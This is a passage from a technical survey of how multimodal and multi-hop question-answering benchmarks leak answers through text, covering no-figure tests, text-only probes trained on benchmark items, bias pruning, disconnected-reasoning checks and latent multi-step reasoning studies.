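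*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) handles the same problem better, in a test of reading comprehension. Three models answered questions from the QuALITY benchmark with the passage deleted, and the researchers dropped a question if at least two models got it right. This removed 49.7% of the questions, against 15.6% expected from guessing, so luck doesn't explain most of the removals. The filter itself lowers the screening models' scores without the passage, so the paper judges the cleaned set with a model that took no part in the screening. That model scored 33% without the passage, where chance is 25%, so the filter had removed much of the leakage but not all of it.

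### Charts and scientific figures

*OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a case similar to the catalyst item. It has 6,077 questions about figures from cell biology papers. One of two language models wrote each question from the figure, its caption and the surrounding text. Each question asks for a result, a mechanism or a new hypothesis, and has six options. The distractors are wrong answers that other models gave to the same question, rewritten to match the key in length and style. Three biologists had to approve every item.

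On a sample of 300 items, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with the figures and 34.7% without them, compared with 16.7% for chance. The score without figures is about eight standard errors above chance, so careful matching of the options and a unanimous expert review had not reduced it to chance level. Without figures, the model kept 44% of its margin over chance. Its lowest score without figures was 25.6%, on the hypothesis questions, but these were also the hardest with figures.

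Smaller models, by contrast, did no better with the figures than without them. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 23.0% with figures and 24.0% without, and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 20.3% and 21.7%. These models hardly beat chance in either condition, so they evidently couldn't use the figures, and the lack of a drop is weak evidence about the items. An auditor who tested only small models would have found almost no leakage and no benefit from the figures.

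Li and colleagues also had language models write distractors directly from the question and its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored between 87.7% and 95.3% on the same 300 questions with the figures shown. They didn't repeat this test without the figures, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from leakage and how much from distractors that are easy to reject after a glance at the figure.

For *MicroVQA*, biologists wrote questions about microscope images along with full answers, and a language model given a standard prompt turned these into multiple-choice items. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 82% and 88% without the images, and adding the images raised their scores by only 2 to 6 points. The questions themselves were hard, since GPT-4o rarely gave a good answer when it had to answer some of them without options. Burgess and colleagues therefore attribute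 the high scores to the options, which often let a model eliminate distractors using information in the question. They then rewrote the items, and the published version is much harder.

An average can hide large differences between types of question. On the 727 items of *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*, seven models scored 10 to 26 points lower without the chart. But they still scored between 78% and 92% on questions about the function of a chart's parts, presumably because anyone who knows what an axis or a legend is for can answer them. On questions about which elements lie in front of others, InternVL3-8B did better without the chart (67.7%) than with it (56.3%). It had apparently learned a usual drawing order, and relying on that was more accurate than reading the chart. Benchmark builders should therefore report the results of this test separately for each type of question.

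### What a right answer without the figure can mean

A high score without figures has at least four possible causes, which need different repairs. The model may know the answer from general knowledge, as with the stages of a viral infection. The stem may give the answer away, as in an example from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* that asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle". The options may contain artefacts, such as the length of option C in the catalyst item. Or the model may have memorised the item.

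Other tests help separate these explanations. If the score stays about as high when the auditor also hides the stem, the options probably reveal the answer, or the model has memorized them. If the model can answer from the stem without the options, it has the knowledge or has seen the item. GPT-4o mostly couldn't do this for the microscopy questions. Memorization can matter even for new items, since the figures in OmniVCBench come from papers published between 2011 and 2017, which the models may well have been trained on.

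None of this settles whether the model ignores the figure when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models. Simple classifiers could identify mirage behaviour from the models' internal activations while the image was present, with up to 75% accuracy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that the labels for mirage behaviour rest largely on how similar a model's responses were with and without the image. But the responses may be similar even when the model uses the image, because the image may confirm what the model had correctly guessed without it.

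### What a wrong answer without the figure leaves open

A score at chance shows that the tested model couldn't answer from the text, at least with that prompt. A model that succeeds with the figure still may not have reasoned over it. For example, the ranking variant of the catalyst item passes the no-figure test if its distractors are well chosen, because nothing in the text favours any of the four orderings. But the giveaway is in the legend, which is part of the figure, so a model shown the figure can use it.

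The original item has a similar weakness, since a solver who spots the crossing can skip the readings. In both cases, a solver needs the figure but can answer without the reasoning the item is supposed to test.

This test is especially weak for questions that need several pieces of evidence, because it removes all of them at once. Each of the 19 questions in *CLEAR* is supposed to need one fact from each of two figures, but the automatic check hid both figures' descriptions together. A question that needed only one figure would also have passed, and the human reviewer had to catch it.

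## Training a text-only model on the benchmark

Most options-only and no-figure tests use models that have never trained on the benchmark's questions. These models can apply general knowledge to an item, but they have had no chance to learn how a particular generator tends to write its correct answers and distractors. A model trained on answered items can learn these patterns, as the text-only chest X-ray model did.

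Suppose a language model has written 1,000 chart items like the catalyst one, and it mentions a cause in 70% of the keys and 5% of the distractors. An untrained solver can only judge whether "as heat deactivates the catalyst" sounds plausible. A solver trained on a few hundred of these items with their answers can learn that an option with a cause is correct 82% of the time (0.70 divided by 0.70 + 3 × 0.05). Human reviewers are much like the untrained solver because they judge examples one at a time, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out.

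### What an untrained model misses

*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how much a text-only check can miss when the model hasn't been trained on the benchmark. The researchers made multiple-choice questions from short clips of people handling objects. Each clip has a label from a fixed list, such as "moving something up", and most of the wrong options were closely related labels, such as "moving something down". The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B each question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and dropped the questions it got right every time. On the remaining test questions, it scored 19.3% without the video, below the 25.7% expected by chance.

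After training on about 57,000 filtered questions with their videos, the model scored 89.6% on the test questions with the video and 49.8% without it. The filter had pushed the starting score without the video below chance, so about 24 of the 30 points gained there reflect something the model learned from the text. Six other models gained at least 20 points without the video, and 1,000 training questions were enough to produce a large effect.

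Shin and colleagues don't identify the pattern, but the way they built the questions suggests part of it. Eight of their 16 groups of related labels had only two members, so they gave questions about those groups two filler options that were never correct. A model that learned to ignore the fillers and otherwise guessed would score 50% on those questions, which make up 43% of the test, and about 36% overall. The rest may come from labels that are more common than others in their group, or from actions that usually go with certain objects.

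The researchers also trained a version of the model while blocking changes to its weights along the directions most active when it reads text alone. That version scored 89.2% with the video and 25.3% without it. The model trained without this restriction scored nearly the same with the video but had learned to answer half the questions without it, so the score with the video did not reveal the shortcut.

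Such patterns matter most when the same generator produces both a model's training questions and the test. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about rooms filmed on video, and most of the questions were generated from templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made from the same templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who looked only at the score with the video could mistake the whole gain for better spatial reasoning.

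Other benchmarks show similar effects. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about surgical images scored 79.4% on questions about actions, and 72.6% when the researchers removed the images. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that training InternVL3-8B on 800,000 spatial questions without any images raised its VSI-Bench score from 42.1 to 50.2. The same training raised its score on MMSI-Bench, another spatial benchmark, only from 28.0 to 28.2, so some benchmarks are much less exposed to text-only shortcuts than others.

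A model can learn a shortcut even if the training and test sets share no questions. An audit in *GeoLatent* (2026) found no question in common between 20,680 training records from SpatialLadder and 4,607 test questions from ViewSpatial, but the two use similar templates. One model scored 44.76% on the test with real images and 43.37% with blank ones. The GeoLatent model also trained on SpatialLadder questions, yet it got most of its above-chance accuracy from the images. Training on similar templates can therefore teach a model the shortcut without making the model depend on it.

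### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues propose that designers train a model on the test set itself to look for such patterns before releasing a benchmark. Their Test-set Stress-Test uses standard cross-validation, so no model is scored on items it was trained on.

The auditor splits the questions at random into k folds, usually five, and fine-tunes a language model on the question text and correct answers from four of them. The model, Qwen2-7B in the main experiments, never receives an image. The auditor scores it on the fifth fold, then repeats the process from the original model, holding out a different fold each time. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.

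For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the key. A numerical question earns partial credit that grows as the model's estimate approaches the correct value. The auditor averages these scores and subtracts the same model's average from before training. If the untrained model gives option C of the catalyst item a probability of 0.40 and the trained one gives it 0.85, the item contributes a gain of 0.45. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one H200 data-centre chip.

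| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.) CV-Bench, which asks about counts, positions and distances in images, also uses templates, and these two benchmarks show by far the largest gains.

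Subtracting the score before training from the score after it helps separate two kinds of shortcut. Knowledge-based shortcuts use what a model already knew, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, and raise the score before training. Statistical shortcuts use patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, and mostly appear as a gain from training. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on the text of the questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU without images comes mostly from prior knowledge. Larger models also score higher on MMMU without images, whereas size makes little difference on VSI-Bench.

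Testing a model without figures, and without first training it on the benchmark, would not reveal the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, and both scores look like guessing. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

The MMMU result of −0.7 depends on the scoring method. If the auditor counts correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain is 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. The probe also had only about 680 training questions per round for MMMU, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. The CV-Bench gain is uncertain too, since it varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs. The main contrast between template-based benchmarks and MMMU still holds despite these uncertainties.

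### Patterns in the answers

Many of the patterns are simple. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

VSI-Bench also asks in what order objects first appear in a video, and certain objects tend to occupy certain places in the correct sequence. This ordinal leakage remains after shuffling, and it arises partly because several questions share a video.

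To see which cues matter, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on hand-chosen features of the text. On questions about the size of an object, it received 61.4% of the available credit, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only the most frequent answers. Almost all of its success came from one feature, the average size of that object type in the training answers. This average is nearly always a good answer for the benchmark's dishwashers, which average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, but a solver needs the visual input for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

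Questions about size also show that knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts can be hard to separate. The same question could involve a knowledge-based shortcut for a model that learned how big a dishwasher is before training on the benchmark, but a statistical one for a model that learned it from the benchmark's other answers.

### Removing the predictable items

A designer who has a score for every question can remove the most predictable ones. This approach comes mainly from AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced while building a set of commonsense problems. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of a dataset and records how often classifiers that didn't train on an item predict its answer correctly. It then removes the most predictable items and repeats the process on the rest.

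Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset whose hypotheses alone reveal many labels. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong language model at the time, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. With a random subset of the same size, it scored 88.3%, so the dataset's smaller size explains little of the drop. Filtering in a single pass left the model at 72.1%, which suggests that filtering in repeated passes helps.

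Human accuracy fell as well, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite's classifiers took both sentences as input, so an item could be predictable because it leaked its label or because it was easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove items that are simply easy. Brown and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving their probe no images, so a question that is easy only with the picture won't get a high score.

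Their version, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and repeats the diagnosis after each batch, because every removal changes the mix of remaining answers. For example, if a designer deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", "3" may become the most common answer.

Removing questions that a text-only model answers easily will lower text-only scores almost by definition. Brown and colleagues therefore look at the gap between a model's scores with and without vision, and compare each pruning method with random removal of the same number of questions. The table shows this gap for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on VSI-Bench's templates.

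| Questions removed from VSI-Bench | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4 |
| 54%, at random | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| 54%, by automated pruning within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54%, by hand-written filters | 16.7 |

Hand-written filters did best, and the researchers used them to make the version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased. The filters use patterns in the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its type. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The trained model's text-only score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

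On MMMU, where the probe had learned little, pruning 100 questions widened another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random, repeated a thousand times, gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8 points, so this pruning did no better than chance.

The filters also changed what VSI-Bench measures. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, and Brown and colleagues warn against treating the new set as a direct replacement. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models dropped by only 6.3 points on the debiased set, to 56.4 and 57.0, and takes this as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points between the two sets before any training on the template questions, so a drop of about that size may reflect the new mix of questions as much as any lost shortcuts. Running the models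 without video would give better evidence of whether they rely on shortcuts.

### Driving questions with machine-written distractors

A language model that writes distractors freely can leave even stronger patterns than templates do. An early example is SWAG, the 2018 predecessor of HellaSwag, which also used a language model to write its wrong endings. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 86.7% after training on SWAG and 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone. It scored 60.4% when the words in those endings were in random order. SWAG's builders had replaced distractors that their classifiers could spot, but those classifiers were weaker than BERT.

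The clearest recent example is *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the driverless taxi company Zoox. The researchers started with 59,940 ten-second clips of traffic seen from above, each labelled with what one road user was doing, such as turning, reversing or changing lane. Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a correct answer, then wrote three distractors. The researchers checked that the correct answers were evenly spread over the four answer positions and looked through a sample for obvious giveaways, such as differences in length.

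Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, the highest of three models that had not been fine-tuned on the benchmark, probably because it had written the distractors. That score would be a modest warning sign. Qwen2-VL-2B, a much smaller model, was then fine-tuned on the questions with their videos and scored 91.9% when tested with the video blanked out. It had scored 23.4% on these items before fine-tuning, so an auditor who tested only that version would have found no leak.

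The 91.9% covers only items that didn't offer "agent not visible" as an option. Kulgod and colleagues separated the others because that option is a reasonable choice when the video is blank. When the option was available but wrong, the model still chose the keyed answer 64.7% of the time, so the wording of that answer evidently influenced it more than the blank video did.

With the video, the fine-tuned model scored 93.8%, while human experts scored 88.7% on a sample of 360 items. The model's score would normally suggest expert-level understanding of traffic.

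To remove the leak, Kulgod and colleagues kept the questions and keys but replaced the distractors. For each item, they picked three other manoeuvres and used real answers Gemini had written for clips of them, changing only the reference to the road user. They then trained a fresh copy of the small model on the new version.

| Model and condition | Machine-written distractors | Borrowed distractors |
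|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained, no video | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained, no video | 32.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained, no video | 29.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned, video blanked | 91.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned, with video | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Borrowing distractors from other items works because Gemini wrote every option as the correct answer to some clip. The correct answer to one item is a distractor in others, so its style no longer reveals whether it is correct. The method requires a fixed list of possible answers that many items share, which the driving questions have and the catalyst item lacks.

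The score with the video also fell, by 18 points. Some of the earlier score had probably come from the wording, but the new distractors might also have been unreasonably hard. A further experiment makes the second explanation less likely. The researchers trained the vision part of the model too, and hid the answer options for many questions early in training so that the model had to describe what it saw. This version scored 92.1% with the video and 29.9% without it, so the questions can be answered from the video.

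The repair probably leaves a small leak, since all four models trained on the borrowed distractors scored between 27.9% and 30.4% without the video. The untrained models' below-chance scores are also a defect, because predictable mistakes give information about the answer key. The study covers one task and one trained model, and Kulgod and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have had little exposure to traffic seen from above. A generator that interpreted the clips more accurately might have written less recognisable distractors.

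### Limits of trained probes

The Test-set Stress-Test trains a text-only model on correct answers from the benchmark, which a model under evaluation normally never sees. A high score for the text-only model therefore shows that the benchmark contains learnable patterns, but not that any particular model uses them. The score is more concerning when the model under evaluation was trained on questions from the same generator, because it has had a similar opportunity to learn those patterns.

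Evidence about whether ordinary models use such patterns is mixed. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers to predict the answers in 19 text benchmarks from features such as counts of single words and word pairs. The classifiers did well on some benchmarks and no better than chance on others. Where they did well, many of the 44 language models tested scored higher on the items the classifiers got right than on the items they got wrong, as the models would if they relied on the same words. But there were enough exceptions that the researchers call their findings inconclusive.

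Random folds can make a benchmark look leakier than it is. If two items use the catalyst chart and the probe trains on the one whose key mentions that Q overtakes R, it can use that memorized fact to answer the other. Keeping all questions about the same chart or scene in one fold prevents this. On VSI-Bench, this grouping lowered the random forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%, mainly on the order-of-appearance questions. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it learned applied to rooms that were not in its training data.

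The scores for individual questions are less dependable than the total. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with Llama 3 8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions remained in that group. The language model and the random forest ranked the questions slightly differently but selected almost entirely different ones for removal. A high total is a reasonable basis for revising the generator, but a designer should read a flagged question before deleting it.

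A low score is only a lower bound on what can be learned from the text, because a stronger model or more training items might reveal more. A text-only model also misses patterns that involve both the visible and the hidden part of an item. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it labelled 70.1% correctly. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the extra word recovered 15% of the items the classifier had missed. In one item, the noun "camera" led the classifier to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, although the word alone doesn't contradict that sentence.

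A text-only probe would also miss the legend-order pattern in the ranking variant of the catalyst item, even after training on thousands of such items.

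## Removing the evidence for one reasoning step

A model may need only a small part of the figure to answer an item, and the no-figure test can't detect this. To find out whether an item requires each of its steps, an auditor has to hide the evidence for one step at a time and leave the rest in place.

### Supporting facts and bridges

Researchers call each reasoning step a hop and questions that need several steps multi-hop. The supporting facts of a multi-hop question are the pieces of evidence that together establish the correct answer. The bridge is the result of one step that the next step needs. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" has two supporting facts: Sam Nujoma was the first president, and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. The bridge is Nujoma, whom the question doesn't name. In a chart question such as "What is the yield at 80 °C of the catalyst that overtakes R?",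 a solver first identifies the bridge, catalyst Q, and then reads its yield.

A stem can describe two steps even when a solver needs only one. If the passages supplied with the Namibian question mention only one person who succeeded a president, the solver can pick him without knowing who came first.

### What HotpotQA turned out to require

Researchers learned this from HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia. Each question usually comes with ten paragraphs, two that the question is about and eight that are irrelevant. The main findings date from 2019 and concern models that are now obsolete, but they explain why later benchmarks are designed as they are.

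In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT to read each paragraph separately and keep the answer from the most promising one. This model couldn't connect two paragraphs, but it scored 67.1 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the words of an answer match the reference. The best published system at the time scored 69.8. On 200 questions with a bridge, graduate students' score fell only from 87.4 with all ten paragraphs to 82.1 without one of the two they supposedly needed.

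One of these questions asks for the former name of the animal protected by a Congolese reserve. The solver is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the solver can go straight to that paragraph.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were like the bonobo question, where the irrelevant paragraphs offered no plausible alternative answer. Of the rest, 26 contained redundant information, 8 had only one step, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. Questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, were harder to answer from one paragraph. The single-paragraph model scored close to chance on those that needed both dates.

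Choosing harder irrelevant paragraphs helped only partly, because retraining reversed most of the drop in the model's score. The score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 when the researchers chose the paragraphs most likely to mislead their model, then rose to 60.1 after they retrained the model on questions with similar paragraphs.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found much the same with a model that scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for random choice. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options, using random names from the paragraphs as distractors. A model given only the question and options scored 68.0%, and one also given the paragraphs scored 70.0%. Better distractors would probably have lowered the 68.0% score. But the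 same kind of reading model scored 76.0% when it was trained to find answers in the text and given the options only at test time, so training on the options seems to have made the model rely less on the paragraphs.

### The disconnected-reasoning condition

These experiments showed that a deliberately limited model can do well, but they did not show how much ordinary models gain from the same shortcuts. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for any model that gives a confidence score with its answer.

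The auditor divides the supporting facts into two groups and runs the model twice, hiding a different group each time. Both runs keep the irrelevant passages. The auditor then takes the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer is correct, the model can reach it by what Trivedi and colleagues call disconnected reasoning, because neither run had all the evidence and no information passed between them.

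In their example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One passage gives 1947 as the year the Cold War began, and another gives it as the year India became independent. With the Cold War passage hidden, the model finds only one country with a stated date of independence, India, and answers confidently. With the India passage hidden, it finds the Cold War but no suitable country. The more confident answer is India, which is correct, even though the model never had to match the two years.

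There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide n supporting facts into two non-empty groups. Each fact can go into either group, which gives 2^n arrangements. Half of these are duplicates because swapping the groups changes nothing, and one of the remainder leaves a group empty. Two facts allow 1 split, three allow 3, and four allow 7. The auditor tries every split and counts the question as open to disconnected reasoning if any split yields the answer, because the reasoning may be weak at only one step.

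XLNet, a strong language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By this test, disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points, leaving 17.5 for reasoning that connected the facts. A much simpler network got roughly as many points from connecting the facts, so most of XLNet's lead came from better use of shortcuts. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) later reported a score of 74.2 for a BERT model, and disconnected reasoning could account for 47.5 of those points.

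This test shows only that a model could skip the step. A model that answers "India" with the Cold War passage hidden may still check the year when it has the passage, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently with partial evidence. The test can also misjudge a model that learned in training when the Cold War began, because that model can still check the year without the passage.

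With multiple-choice items, every extra split also gives a guesser another chance to pass. HotpotQA mostly avoids this problem because its answers are free text. With four options, a model that guesses anew on each split passes at least one of three splits 58% of the time and at least one of seven 87% of the time. An auditor needs these figures as the baselines for items with three and four supporting facts, respectively.

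Trivedi and colleagues also used the idea to make a harder test. For each question, the model gets one set of paragraphs with both supporting facts and two sets with one of them missing, and must judge whether each set is sufficient. It gets credit for its answer only if all three judgements are right. A model that never connects the facts has little basis for detecting that one is missing. XLNet, trained specifically for disconnected reasoning, scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on this version, so the change made the shortcut much less effective but far from useless.

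### Building questions that need their bridge

In *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), the same four researchers then tried to block the shortcut in advance. They started from this calculation: if a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete a four-step chain 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it can also guess the last answer without the earlier steps 70% of the time, the shortcut succeeds more often than the reasoning, and adding more steps to the question only widens the gap.

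The researchers collected single-step questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to the first appears in the second. They then trained models to answer each question without information it should require. For the first question, they removed the passage. For the second, they kept the passage, along with nine irrelevant ones, but blanked out the first question's answer, so that "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" became "Who succeeded ___?". They dropped any question the models still answered too well. About three quarters of the first questions survived, but only 26.5% of the second ones, which suggests that two questions that fit together rarely depend on each other.

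Crowd workers turned the surviving pairs, and longer chains of them, into about 25,000 natural questions with two to four steps. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The irrelevant ones come from paragraphs that support other single-step questions, so they also look like evidence.

| F1 score | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
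| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |

The shortcut scores fell by about half, while human scores fell by only 6.5 points, so the questions didn't just become obscure. When the researchers skipped the filter for the bridge, the single-paragraph score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. But they had a language model write the unfiltered questions, and its wording may account for some of the rise.

The researchers also had to avoid splitting related questions between the training and test sets, because multi-step questions built from the same pool of single-step questions overlap. When they divided the questions at random, a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5, compared with 3.4 when they kept related questions from being split.

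This filter uses models from about 2020, so a current model that has memorized more of Wikipedia may be able to answer some of the questions that passed it, even with the bridge blanked out.

### Several images, of which one is enough

When an item has several images, an auditor can run a simple version of this test by hiding whole images. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 such items from 19 public benchmarks. Of these, 21.2% can be answered from one image, and another 3.0% from the question alone. The combined share varies a lot between benchmarks, and is 55.8% for MaRVL, which asks whether a statement is true of a pair of photographs. These figures exclude items designed to test whether a model can find the right image or page.

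First, four open models from different families tried to answer each item from a single image. The audit removed the 545 items that all four answered correctly under every rotation of the options, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then answered each remaining item with and without its images and named a single image that was enough to answer it, if there was one. A person settled their disagreements. On a sample of 1,000 items, human reviewers agreed with the audit's verdict 82.6% of the time and with each other 82.3% of the time, so the headline percentages depend on judgements that careful people often disagree about.

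To check the verdicts, Cho and colleagues tested 23 other models with all but one image greyed out. They calculated a recovery ratio,

(accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only).

If a model scores 30% from the text, 40% with one image and 80% with all of them, the ratio is 0.2, because one image adds 10 of the 50 points that all the images add. The median ratio was 0.78 on items that the audit had removed because one image or the question was enough, and 0.18 on the items it had kept. This is good evidence that the audit separated two kinds of item, but weaker evidence about any single item, because the researchers averaged over the choice of visible image. If just one of four images gives the answer, the ratio is only about 0.25, even though that image is enough. Counting an item as solved when any one image leads to the right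 answer would overstate how many items can be solved from one image, because it also counts lucky guesses.

Models also rely on a single image when they shouldn't. On the items that the audit kept, Cho and colleagues found that 75% to 85% of three models' wrong answers repeated an answer the same model had given from a single image. A wrong option picked at random would match in about half of cases. Some distractors may be tempting however many images a model sees, but the gap was still 17 to 23 points after the researchers set aside wrong answers that the model had also given from the text alone. Removing the bad items thus keeps the shortcut from raising scores, but models still use it.

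*ASTERISM* also offers some of the best evidence on whether language models can write items of this kind. Claude Fable 5 rewrote questions and options for sets of images, mostly sets whose original items had failed, so that every option combined evidence from different images. GPT-5.6 Sol checked that exactly one option was correct. Human reviewers, who hadn't yet seen the answer key, answered 94% of the rewrites correctly and judged that 98% needed more than one image. The 1,406 rewrites in the benchmark also passed the single-image filter. So a current model can write questions that draw on several images if it is told to and the questions then go through several checks. The reviewers' judgement doesn't rule out cues in the wording.

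### Facts that the auditor can't hide

Some multi-step questions come with no passage or figure, so the solver has to recall every fact. An auditor can't remove a fact from a model's memory, so the builders of such tests try to choose facts that prevent the solver from reaching the final answer without working out the intermediate one.

The SOCRATES dataset (2024, revised 2025) deals with questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model may answer correctly without using the year, because Johansson is American and her name often appears near "United States" in training text. To prevent this shortcut, the dataset excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. With those questions removed, the best models, without writing out any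 reasoning, answered correctly about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country and about 5% when it was a year.

Another way to rule out remembered links is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking questions that join two of them. The models failed, though they could sometimes join a made-up fact to a real one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of such models' internals, which found that a model often retrieves the bridge correctly but doesn't use it in its later layers.

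Recent models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote question templates in which always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Without visible reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. (Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and sees a small chance that some went undetected.) He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, so that a two-step question starting from the phrase would take only one step.

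In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) automatically generated chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They discarded a chain if the database directly linked any two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, and tested each model's memory only on chains whose individual facts it could recall. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory. They answered all the two-step questions correctly when the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains.

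At six steps, the same three models scored between 4% and 29% with invented names and between 36% and 71% with real ones. Detkov and colleagues attribute the difference to the models using memory alongside the prompt. That may be right, but real names also let a model judge which answer sounds plausible, which the invented names were meant to prevent. Benchmark builders who have a choice should prefer invented names.

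Until recently, a correct instant answer to a four-step question was a reason to suspect a shortcut. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) weakens that inference. One of its 24 prompts starts from the city where Einstein was born and goes to the longest river through it, the national capital farthest downstream, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. The model had to reply immediately with the element's name. Other versions of the prompt start further along the chain.

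| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

These percentages come from 20 to 50 runs of the same few prompts, so they are weak evidence about other chains. Subramani estimates GPT-6 Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and GPT-5.6 Sol's at two or three. He thinks memorised answers are unlikely because he made up the questions himself.

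### Supplying a step instead of hiding it

Each row of that table gives the model the result of one more step. Where the score jumps, the step just supplied was probably hard. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) turns this into a procedure for questions about sound.

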